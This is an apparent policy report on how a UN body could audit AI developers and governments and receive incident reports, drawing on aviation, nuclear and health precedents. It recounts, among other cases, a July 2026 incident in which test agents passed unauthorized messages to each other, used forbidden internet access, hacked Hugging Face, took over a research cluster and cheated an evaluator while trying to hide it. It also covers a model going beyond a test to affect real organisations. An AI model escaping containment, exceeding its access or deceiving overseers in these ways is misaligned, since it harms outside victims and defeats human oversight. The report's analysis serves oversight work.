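| Guidance and information | Manuals, tools and safety warnings | Test methods and warnings about new dangers |
| Licensing | Certificates for pilots and airlines | Approval before training or release |
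| Surveillance | Continuing inspections | Continuing checks on developers |
| Resolving problems | Making an airline correct a fault, or grounding it | Making a developer correct a fault, or withdrawing a model |

A country can do well on the first five by passing laws and hiring people. The last three show whether it uses them.

The score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. The world average is just under 70%.

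A low score doesn't necessarily mean anyone is in immediate danger, so ICAO has a separate notice for immediate risks, the *significant safety concern*. It applies when a state creates such a risk by letting an airline or other license holder keep operating below the minimum international standards. The state gets about two weeks to reply or fix the problem. If ICAO confirms the concern, it tells the other members, and later the public if the problem persists.

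ICAO's member states can keep a plane out of their countries, although ICAO itself cannot ground it. When ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, it found that the regulator had not checked airlines properly before certifying them. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published its concern in June, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from opening new US routes. Thailand reorganized its regulator and examined its airlines again, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017 without anyone having to take the matter to the Security Council.

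The threat worked because an airline needs permission to land abroad. But an AI company can serve foreign customers over the internet, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public. The import bans that Ho's group suggested could still put pressure on a government that failed an audit, but the threat would be much weaker against the United States and China than it was against Thailand, because their home markets are so large.

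Aviation also shows that an audit of a regulator can miss serious failures. The United States has scored far above the world average, yet its regulator left much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The regulator had laws, staff and procedures but still failed to understand a dangerous piece of software. This could happen at least as easily in AI, where developers know far more about their products than any government does.

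For now, auditors would more often find no oversight at all. The United States has no federal license for training or releasing a frontier model. China requires providers to register public AI services and assess their security. Auditors would give it some credit for this, though much of that review concerns political content. These gaps are public knowledge, so the Security Council would learn little from the first round of audits, but governments would get a common list of things to fix.

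### Examining developers: what auditors could check

#### Dangerous capabilities

Auditors can establish that a model has a dangerous capability by watching the model use it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes its test of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI reported that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model never did.

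The conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An auditor could report from this that the ability exists, but not that a member of the public could use it against a real company.

How often auditors visit also matters. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. An auditor who came once a year could have missed the whole change.

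A failed attempt to draw out an ability proves much less than a successful one, because the testers may have used the wrong method or the model may have recognized the test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Testing can also do harm. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, it gave the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published a report on the incident and has changed its practice. An international body that ran such tests would need its own containment rules and would have to report its accidents to someone.

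#### Security of model weights

Auditors can check who has permission to copy a model's weights and whether the servers limit outgoing data, and they can hire hackers to try to break in. A 2024 RAND report on securing weights comes close to a standard. It proposed five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable states.

A successful break-in by the hired hackers would prove that a weakness exists. If they fail, a better-funded intelligence service might still succeed, or might already have done so and erased its tracks. Auditors could therefore judge how hard a theft would be, but they could seldom certify that none had happened.

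#### Internal governance

Auditors would compare what a company says it does with what it actually does. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August risk report.

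An auditor might have found this within weeks, since checking whether a filter is running on all the traffic takes no theory of AI risk. It is harder to judge whether a company's leaders would stop a profitable project that had become dangerous. Board minutes and interviews would help, but people who know auditors will read the minutes may write them accordingly.

#### Incident logs

Logs are probably the best evidence of what a model has already done, but companies can overlook things in their own logs. Over the summer, Anthropic reported four intrusions by its models. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed that set in August while preparing files for METR, before METR had read anything. This led them to the fourth intrusion, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment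 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing further of similar severity. No team of human auditors could read so many transcripts, so they would also have to use AI, preferably including at least one model that the company under examination did not make. They would also need some assurance that the logs were complete.

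### Checking computing use

Computing use has the best-developed methods on paper, although many of the tools do not exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, ask how states could check each other's compliance even when one of them is determined to cheat. They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to do four things:

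1. *Confirm what the developer trained.* They could repeat parts of the declared training on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match.
2. *Test that same model*, so that the developer cannot submit a weaker one in its place.
3. *Account for the rest of the data center's capacity.*
4. *Look for hidden data centers*, or for large collections of chips spread over many places.

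The third task is to check whether the work a developer declares accounts for all the computation its chips did. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 90 days they can do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations and the power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, about two-thirds of the computation is unaccounted for. The developer may have used it to serve customers or to train a second model.

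Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence for these tasks. Each could in principle be enough on its own if states built it fully, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Unsolved technical problems; each side may distrust the other's suppliers |
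| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and similar signals, and trusted computers check whether the declared work accounts for them | Developers may be able to fake the work; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations through a protected, confidential channel | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
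| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies collect their own evidence | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but a country could probably evade the three that rely on hardware until researchers solve the remaining problems. An early inspectorate with only the human layers in place could easily learn more about the more open country. Engineers in California talk to reporters and change employers, and some would talk to inspectors, while engineers on a secret project in an authoritarian country would risk prison for doing so. The more open country's government would then complain that the agreement bound it more tightly than its rival.

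Verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it, especially if the device that monitors a chip can also switch it off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

They also point out that verification cannot show whether a rule is good. A model could score below the agreed limit on a test of biological knowledge and still be dangerous.

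### Tools from the nuclear inspectors

Another approach is to adapt methods that already work elsewhere. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the nuclear agency uses to evaluate countries. The agency draws on what states declare, what inspectors collect, and other information, such as news reports and tips from other governments. It trusts a conclusion more when all three agree.

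Three tools illustrate the range of difficulty:

- *A database of public information* is the easiest to copy. The agency's software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's or company's consent.
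- *Voluntary reporting* is of medium difficulty. States tell the agency more than they have to, for instance about trade in uranium ore concentrates. AI developers already publish documents about new models, and could add incidents, the results of attempts to break their safeguards, and the computing power they used.
- *A physical inventory* is the hardest. Nuclear facilities list every item of nuclear material they hold. AI data centers could list their chips, servers and networking equipment in the same way, but only an authority with the power to demand the list could make this work.

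The easier a tool is to introduce, the less an auditor would learn from it about a company with something to hide. In July, a public database would have recorded Hugging Face's announcement of the intrusion but not whose agents were responsible. The database would become more useful later, when combined with inventories. If a company declared 20,000 chips at a site, but public records of construction and electricity supply suggested a much larger installation, inspectors would know to ask about the discrepancy.

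The analogy with nuclear material works for chips but not for models. Making more plutonium takes a large, conspicuous plant, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Krawec also notes that no formal standards exist for verifying AI development and suggests an international research initiative to write them, perhaps within the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

### What outside examiners achieve now

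Private evaluators have made considerable progress in 2026, and most of the public evidence comes from METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of agents going rogue inside the companies that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, but no Chinese company did.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

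The review of October 20 dealt with misalignment. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with this as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. That reason will weaken with the next model, which will be more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

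The public version of Anthropic's report left out some evidence that the reviewers saw, including examples that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A diplomat who had only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and would have had no way of knowing it.

The terms of the review were weak because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, though it removed nothing. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company says evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially.

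With better access, METR saw evidence that it could not publish. Its next assessment, in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, on the grounds that it might help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust METR about the evidence they can't see. That may be reasonable for readers in San Francisco, but the Chinese government would probably not trust an American nonprofit in the same way.

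In a companion review, METR came close to the kind of finding an international auditor would make. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it also compared them with an early-warning threshold that Anthropic itself had set, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

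More companies are about to hire auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX reached with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to engage outside auditors by December 31. More people should then learn how to examine a frontier laboratory, though the companies will choose their own auditors.

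Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks talk of auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make standardized claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests.

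Her objection is strong for loss of control, and METR's own doubts about Anthropic's methods support it. It is weaker elsewhere. Auditors could start with questions that can be answered, such as whether a filter is on, whether weights are well guarded and how many chips a company has, while researchers work on the harder ones.

### What companies must already tell governments

National and regional laws now require some developers to report incidents, so an international body could build its reporting system on these requirements. The three most relevant laws differ in which incidents companies must report and how quickly.

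| Law | Who must report? | What, and how fast? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Serious incidents, "without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority |
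| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

A company may have to report an incident under one set of rules but not another. The EU's code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. The law also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute.

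California requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries would be especially useful to an auditor because companies keep some models to themselves, and outsiders cannot test those models unless the company lets them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report disclosed a model that the company had not released and had no plans to release.

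None of the three laws sets up a channel to the UN. The EU's act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement protecting it, but does not mention international organizations. California's emergency office may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's law does not appear to provide for an international recipient either. The federal government could forward what it received from the states, subject to its own secrecy rules, but an international body could not require it to.

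From 2027, California must publish an annual summary of incidents, anonymized and combined. An international body could use it to follow trends, but not to make a finding about a particular company. To get individual reports, the body would need either a change in the laws or an agreement with the governments that hold the reports. Europe is probably the easier place to start, because its law already accepts the principle of sharing information abroad. A Chinese developer that kept a model within China would not have to report under any of these laws.

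### Weighing the two designs

The first design is much less intrusive, because an auditor of governments sees laws, staffing and inspection records, while an auditor of developers may see the weights, code and security flaws, which are among the most valuable secrets in the world economy. Technical methods might reduce this problem. For example, inspectors could run their tests on a sealed computer that released only the results. But both sides would have to trust the computer, and no rival power has yet tried hard to break such a system.

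The cost of examining developers is mostly staff. Running a test can be cheap. Thesis9 puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in at about $50. But designing the network and interpreting the result took specialists whom AI companies would also want to hire. The UK institute has had a budget of roughly £66 million a year, and it works by agreement with companies rather than searching for hidden projects. ICAO can audit a country by sending a small team for a week or two. AI audits would cost even less at first, because only a few countries have frontier developers to supervise.

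*Secret and military work* is the worst gap in the first design. The aviation treaty applies only to civil aircraft, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so auditors who followed either example would not examine military systems. The second design could go further, because a power meter works equally well in an army's data center, if the army lets someone install it, and satellites and informants might reveal a large undeclared site. But methods designed to find thousands of chips would miss a small targeting system, or an army that adapted an existing model to a new use.

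*Open-weight models*, which their developers let anyone download, are the easiest to test because auditors need nobody's permission. Auditors could have results within days of a model's release, but by then thousands of people may have copies and some will have removed the safeguards, which makes these models the hardest to control. An audit therefore helps most before release. Auditors of governments could check whether national law requires one, and auditors of developers could carry it out. After release, auditors could still tell hospitals and power companies which attacks to prepare for.

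The designs can also be combined, as ICAO's visits to airlines show. A body could audit governments routinely and examine a few developers in each country to check the regulator's account. Governments would accept this more easily than an inspectorate with a general right of entry, particularly if the inspectors worked alongside national regulators. The arrangement would still need consent from the US and Chinese governments, and the sample might miss the most serious problems that developers were hiding.

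## What would a report contain, when would it be sent and who could read it?

Auditors would need more than one kind of report. A warning that AI agents are attacking hospitals has to go out within hours, before anyone can check it properly, but a finding that a company broke a rule has to withstand a legal challenge from the company. Auditors could use three documents, modelled on the IAEA's annual reports, referrals and direct notices. The deadlines below are suggestions, based on practice in aviation, public health and the UN's own monitoring bodies.

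| | Regular report | Special report | Urgent notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Trends in all four kinds of threat, counts of incidents, gaps in the auditors' access | The facts of one case, the evidence, the standard, the finding and any replies | What happened, who may be at risk, what they should do, what is still unknown |
| Trigger | The calendar | A severe incident, or an audit that uncovers a serious breach | Harm that could spread before a full inquiry ends |
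| Deadline | Every six months | Preliminary report in 30 days, final report in about four months | 24 hours after the body learns of the event |
| Author | The permanent staff | A team appointed for the case | The head of the body |
| Political approval | None | None for the finding; a board vote for a formal referral | None |

### The regular report

A yearly report would often be out of date by the time it arrived, because AI's abilities can change a great deal within months. The UN team on ISIL and Al-Qaida already reports every six months.

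The report would have to state how many developers the auditors had examined and how many had refused them access. Otherwise readers could mistake better reporting for greater danger. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had none. Meta disclosed a similar case soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In July, a safety ranking based on disclosed incidents would have put the two most open companies at the bottom. The regular report should therefore probably give combined figures for all developers, and name a company only if a special report has already done so.

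### The special report

Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed what the public still did not know, taking some of the questions from the researcher Stephen Casper. Their list would make a good outline for a special report:

- how hard it was to escape from the test environment;
- what instructions and incentives the models had;
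- how the models' safeguards differed from those of public versions;
- whether earlier incidents should have warned the company;
- how long detection and repair took, and how soon the company told the people affected;
- whether any of the harm was continuing.

An auditor would add the standard, the finding and a grade for the strength of each piece of evidence, such as "confirmed from logs" or "reported by one government". The grades matter because readers will fill gaps in the evidence with their own suspicions, as American and British leaders did with Iraq's missing weapons.

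A report should cover the company's conduct and the model's behavior in separate chapters. This would meet the objection that Tucker and colleagues made to the Scientific Panel's brief. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, called for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. Separate chapters would let a government accept the account of what the agents did while disputing what the company should have done about it.

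### The urgent notice

An urgent notice can be very short. California's law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena consider this too little for a full account, but they would accept a simple notice first and the details later where a long report would interfere with repairs. A notice to the UN would also have to identify who else might be at risk.

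Early notices will contain mistakes and omissions. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) named only Hugging Face as an outside victim. A week later, the company added that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. The head of the body should mark early claims as provisional and send corrections to everyone who received the original notice.

### Who approves it

A board of governments should have no say over a report's wording. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown the text later, but in 2014 they removed figures that broke down emissions by countries' income. In 2018, the United States accused Russia of pressing the UN's experts on North Korea to alter a report, and then opposed publishing the altered version.

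The board could still decide, within a fixed period such as 30 days, whether to refer a breach formally. The auditors' finding would be sent out however the board voted. Some governments would resent paying for a body that could embarrass them without their consent, so the auditors might lose funding or members because of this rule.

### How a severity threshold could work

States have not agreed on a scale for AI incidents. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Costa Rica proposed comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reporting before the 2027 meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Nuclear safety, public health and the OECD each offer a partial model.

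The *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* (INES) has levels from 0 to 7, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate an event on harm to people and the environment, on the loss of barriers and control inside the plant, and on how many layers of protection failed. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at level 7. A near miss can reach level 3, as one did in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Countries are supposed to tell the IAEA about events at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

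The most useful part of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale for AI is probably its rating for failed protections, because an AI's escape would receive a rating even before it did much damage. The scale's weakness is that countries rate their own events. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on the second day and raised it to level 7 a month later.

The World Health Organization's *decision instrument* produces a yes or no. A government answers four questions about an outbreak:

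1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Officials can answer the questions with very little information, which suits the first day of a crisis. For a few diseases, including smallpox, the government must report even a single case. An AI body could have a similar list of events that always require notice, starting with the theft of a frontier model's weights.

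The OECD's *common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published in 2025, is a form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The items include the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system. The OECD also distinguishes an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which plausibly could. A shared form would let governments compare cases, but they would still need a rule on who should receive the reports.

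The July break-in comes out differently under each approach. The first two rows are illustrations, because nobody has adapted those systems to AI.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style scale (illustration) | Level 2 or 3 out of 7 | Limited harm, but several protections failed |
| WHO-style questions (illustration) | Notify within 24 hours | The event was unexpected and could have spread across borders |
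| OECD's incident monitor | An incident | The break-in counted as disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's law | No report required | No qualifying harm, in the state's view |

The OECD monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is separate from the common framework. AI generated its "critical infrastructure" label, which the OECD does not present as an official view. The label seems too strong for a website that hosts models and datasets. In California, a senior official in the governor's emergency office told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

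An AI body could use WHO-style questions on the first day, rate the event on a numbered scale once it knew more, and record it on the OECD's form.

### Too low or too high

If the reporting threshold is too low, important cases are hard to find among minor ones. If 20 developers each sent one notice a week, the body would receive more than 1,000 a year, and few ambassadors would read even the summaries. Companies that searched their logs most carefully would also have the most to report, which might discourage them from searching.

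Reporting can also harm those who report. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. An AI company that expected import bans or a falling share price after every notice would have a similar reason to regret reporting.

If the reporting threshold is too high, governments learn about a danger only after it has hurt people, when they could already read about it in the news. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, and Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behavior.

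According to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because the test measured hacking ability and was not designed to produce an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better, but lawyers could have argued about it for weeks while the state knew nothing.

The evidence also came too late for California's 15-day deadline, which had passed by early August. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. By September, the Scientific Panel had concluded that agents "cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it". As Arnold and Llerena argue, incident reporting is meant to produce this kind of information, so a law should not require a company to have it before a report is due.

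European law may have had a similar gap. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so the five-day deadline in the EU's code might not have applied. His argument is strongest for the unreleased model that caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the exemption might not cover it if OpenAI had already put it on the European market.

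Arnold and Llerena would require a basic report whenever an event is unexpected, indicates advanced abilities in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. These criteria are vague, but that does little harm when the report is short and confidential. An international body could therefore set a low threshold for reports to its staff and a much higher one for reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council, with the staff deciding which events meet the higher threshold.

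### When the clock starts

A reporting rule also has to define when its deadline starts. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the deadline runs only from when executives understand an event, a company gets more time to report when its staff don't pass warnings up to them.

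The WHO's rules give governments 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it. An AI rule could likewise allow 72 hours from the first credible alert by an employee or a monitoring system. Staff would need help recognizing one, so a company could give every team that runs agents a list of indicators for loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compared the July events with such a list and found at least two indicators: an agent had gained access it had no legitimate reason to have, and it had pursued a goal its developers did not intend.

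### What to keep secret

A security weakness is most dangerous before it is fixed, so auditors should tell the people who can fix it before they tell anyone else. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out after the company had closed the hole that the agents used to get in. Auditors would also need a deadline, such as the 90 days that many security researchers allow, so that a slow company could not postpone publication indefinitely. A few dangers cannot be fixed, such as a model that anyone can download and that helps people make a pathogen. In that case, the report should give the conclusion and permanently leave out the method.

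*Trade secrets* last longer, and the company has considerable influence over what counts as one. In California, the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies for legislators and the governor may omit whatever companies describe as trade secrets. Readers can lose a lot this way, as they did when Anthropic removed METR's most informative evidence. A company under audit should be able to propose cuts, but someone independent should decide on them.

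*Intelligence sources* belong to the government that supplied the information. The auditors could agree not to name that government, but they should say which conclusions depend on intelligence and should not base a finding on intelligence alone.

The usual compromise is a public summary with a restricted annex. Each year, the IAEA gives its Board a restricted report on safeguards and publishes a statement of the main conclusions. All 193 UN members could read a similar summary on AI, and so could companies and the press.

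The annex would cause more trouble. In December 2002, the Security Council's five permanent members received Iraq's full weapons declaration, while the ten elected members got a much shorter version without details that could have helped someone build weapons. Some of the elected members objected to being treated as second-class. With AI, the permanent members are a large part of the problem, because an annex describing an unrepaired weakness at OpenAI would help Chinese and Russian intelligence, and one about DeepSeek would be just as useful to the United States. The auditors should therefore keep the details needed to exploit a weakness. Delegates could read the rest of the annex in a supervised room, without taking copies.

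In a closed Council meeting, diplomats can question the auditors without being given a document. Informal consultations have no official record, and after a formal private meeting the Council can leave the only copy of the record with the Secretary-General. But closed meetings exclude most of the other 178 member states, one of which may be the victim, and participants often describe the discussion to reporters afterwards.

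Marking a report "restricted" does little to keep it confidential. The IAEA circulates restricted reports on countries such as Iran to its member states, and news agencies often quote them the same day. Leaks inform the public, but the leaker chooses which parts to release, and the country concerned may read the accusation in the press before it has prepared an answer. AI auditors should write every restricted report expecting it to leak, and publish the summary when they circulate the report.

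### The right of reply

Aviation has a good procedure for replies. Investigators of an international accident send their draft to the other countries involved, which have 60 days to comment. The investigators must then either amend the report or, if the country prefers, attach its comments. An AI body could give the company, its home government and the victim 30 days to comment. The company and its government might well disagree, so each should be able to reply separately. None of them should have the power to block publication, which Anthropic had over METR's review.

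There is no time to get the company's statement before sending an urgent notice. The safest course is to leave out a suspect's name until the evidence is firm, and to send the company's statement later as an update. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not know which model was behind it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that people would probably have called the same intrusion "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately. Naming the wrong country in a notice could therefore cause a crisis between governments over a company's accident.

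Companies will also worry that a frank reply will help someone sue them. Aviation investigators reduce this problem by aiming to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and their rules limit other uses of witness statements and cockpit recordings. An AI auditor that makes findings about breaches cannot promise as much protection. States could bar the use of a prompt and honest notice in court but still allow use of the final finding. Victims could fairly object, since the notice might be their best evidence.

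### What happened in July 2026

Mission Local reports that during OpenAI's test of hacking skills, about 1,200 agents found an unauthorized message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date | Event | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first unauthorized message for others | – |
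| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access | – |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then resumes testing | – |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source | 5 |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 9 |
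| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports | 46 |
| September 21 | The Scientific Panel publishes its brief | 72 |
| September 23 | The Security Council meets; Australia reveals a separate intrusion | 74 |

OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it. The long delays came before that, while the company did not understand what its agents were doing, and afterwards, while the Council had no set procedure for taking up the matter. Küsters notes that what the public knows about the case depends on what two companies are willing to share.

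### How a reporting body would have handled it: an illustration

Suppose that a reporting body had existed, that both companies had agreed to notify it, and that the suggested deadlines had applied.

*The urgent notice.* Hugging Face notifies the body by July 16. Because the event is unexpected and could spread, the head of the body sends a confidential notice by July 17 to every UN member and to the presidents of the General Assembly and Security Council. The notice names no suspect. The body also asks all frontier developers to check whether their agents are responsible. OpenAI's agents were still moving through OpenAI's own network until July 19, so a quick check might have stopped them a day or two sooner.

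Requiring OpenAI to report within 24 hours would have gained nothing in July, because the company connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and disclosed this the next day. But if the team that saw the forbidden internet access in late May had notified the body within 72 hours, auditors could have asked questions about six weeks before the break-in. This depends on the low threshold, since nobody would have told the Security Council that agents were leaving each other messages.

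Notifying all members would also reach countries outside the narrow US-China deal on AI incidents that the Center on International Cooperation mentions. Australia, for example, could have begun checking its own systems in July.

For the special report, the body appoints a team on July 22. By August 21, the team publishes a preliminary report with the facts but no finding. The Council has this version on September 23. Around the same time, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the American government receive the full draft, and they have until late October to reply. The final report comes out around November 22. If it finds a breach, the board has until December 22 to vote on a referral.

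This is two months slower than the Scientific Panel's brief, but it gives the Council a finding on whether OpenAI met an agreed standard for containing its agents. The team also sets its own scope, so it can examine the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, which the outside researchers had no mandate to cover, and a separate incident in May that OpenAI has confirmed involved its agents.

The regular report for January to June would not cover the break-in, although it might count the warning signs in May if OpenAI had reported them. The next edition, early in 2027, would list the case with the escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed and the intrusion in Australia. If the auditors had recorded how many logs each company searched, a government whose country has no AI companies could then see whether such escapes were becoming more common or companies were only searching more.

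## Would the Security Council or the General Assembly act on such a report?

The General Assembly would probably debate a report on AI security threats and might recommend a response. The Security Council would probably discuss a serious finding, but it is very unlikely to impose duties on an American or Chinese developer if that developer's government objects. The United States has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. China wants the UN to lead, but it did not mention inspectors in its statements to the Council in late 2026, as Xinhua reported them.

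### What governments have said

#### The United States

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, represented the United States at the Council's AI debate in September 2025 and rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He repeated this at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*). On September 23, 2026, he told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports.

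The administration also distrusts the forums themselves. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that many international efforts favor burdensome regulation and are open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party. It would rather set standards by exporting American technology, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

Kratsios left some room for dialogue, because he objected only to where it might lead. Two days after he spoke, the White House announced an incident channel with China. It had also reached an accord under which American companies will hire outside auditors. The administration therefore seems to accept audits and incident reports as long as no international body controls them.

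The United States might object even to a UN report that only gave advice. It voted against appointing the members of the Scientific Panel, which does not make recommendations. A later president might not object. In March 2024, under Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote.

#### China

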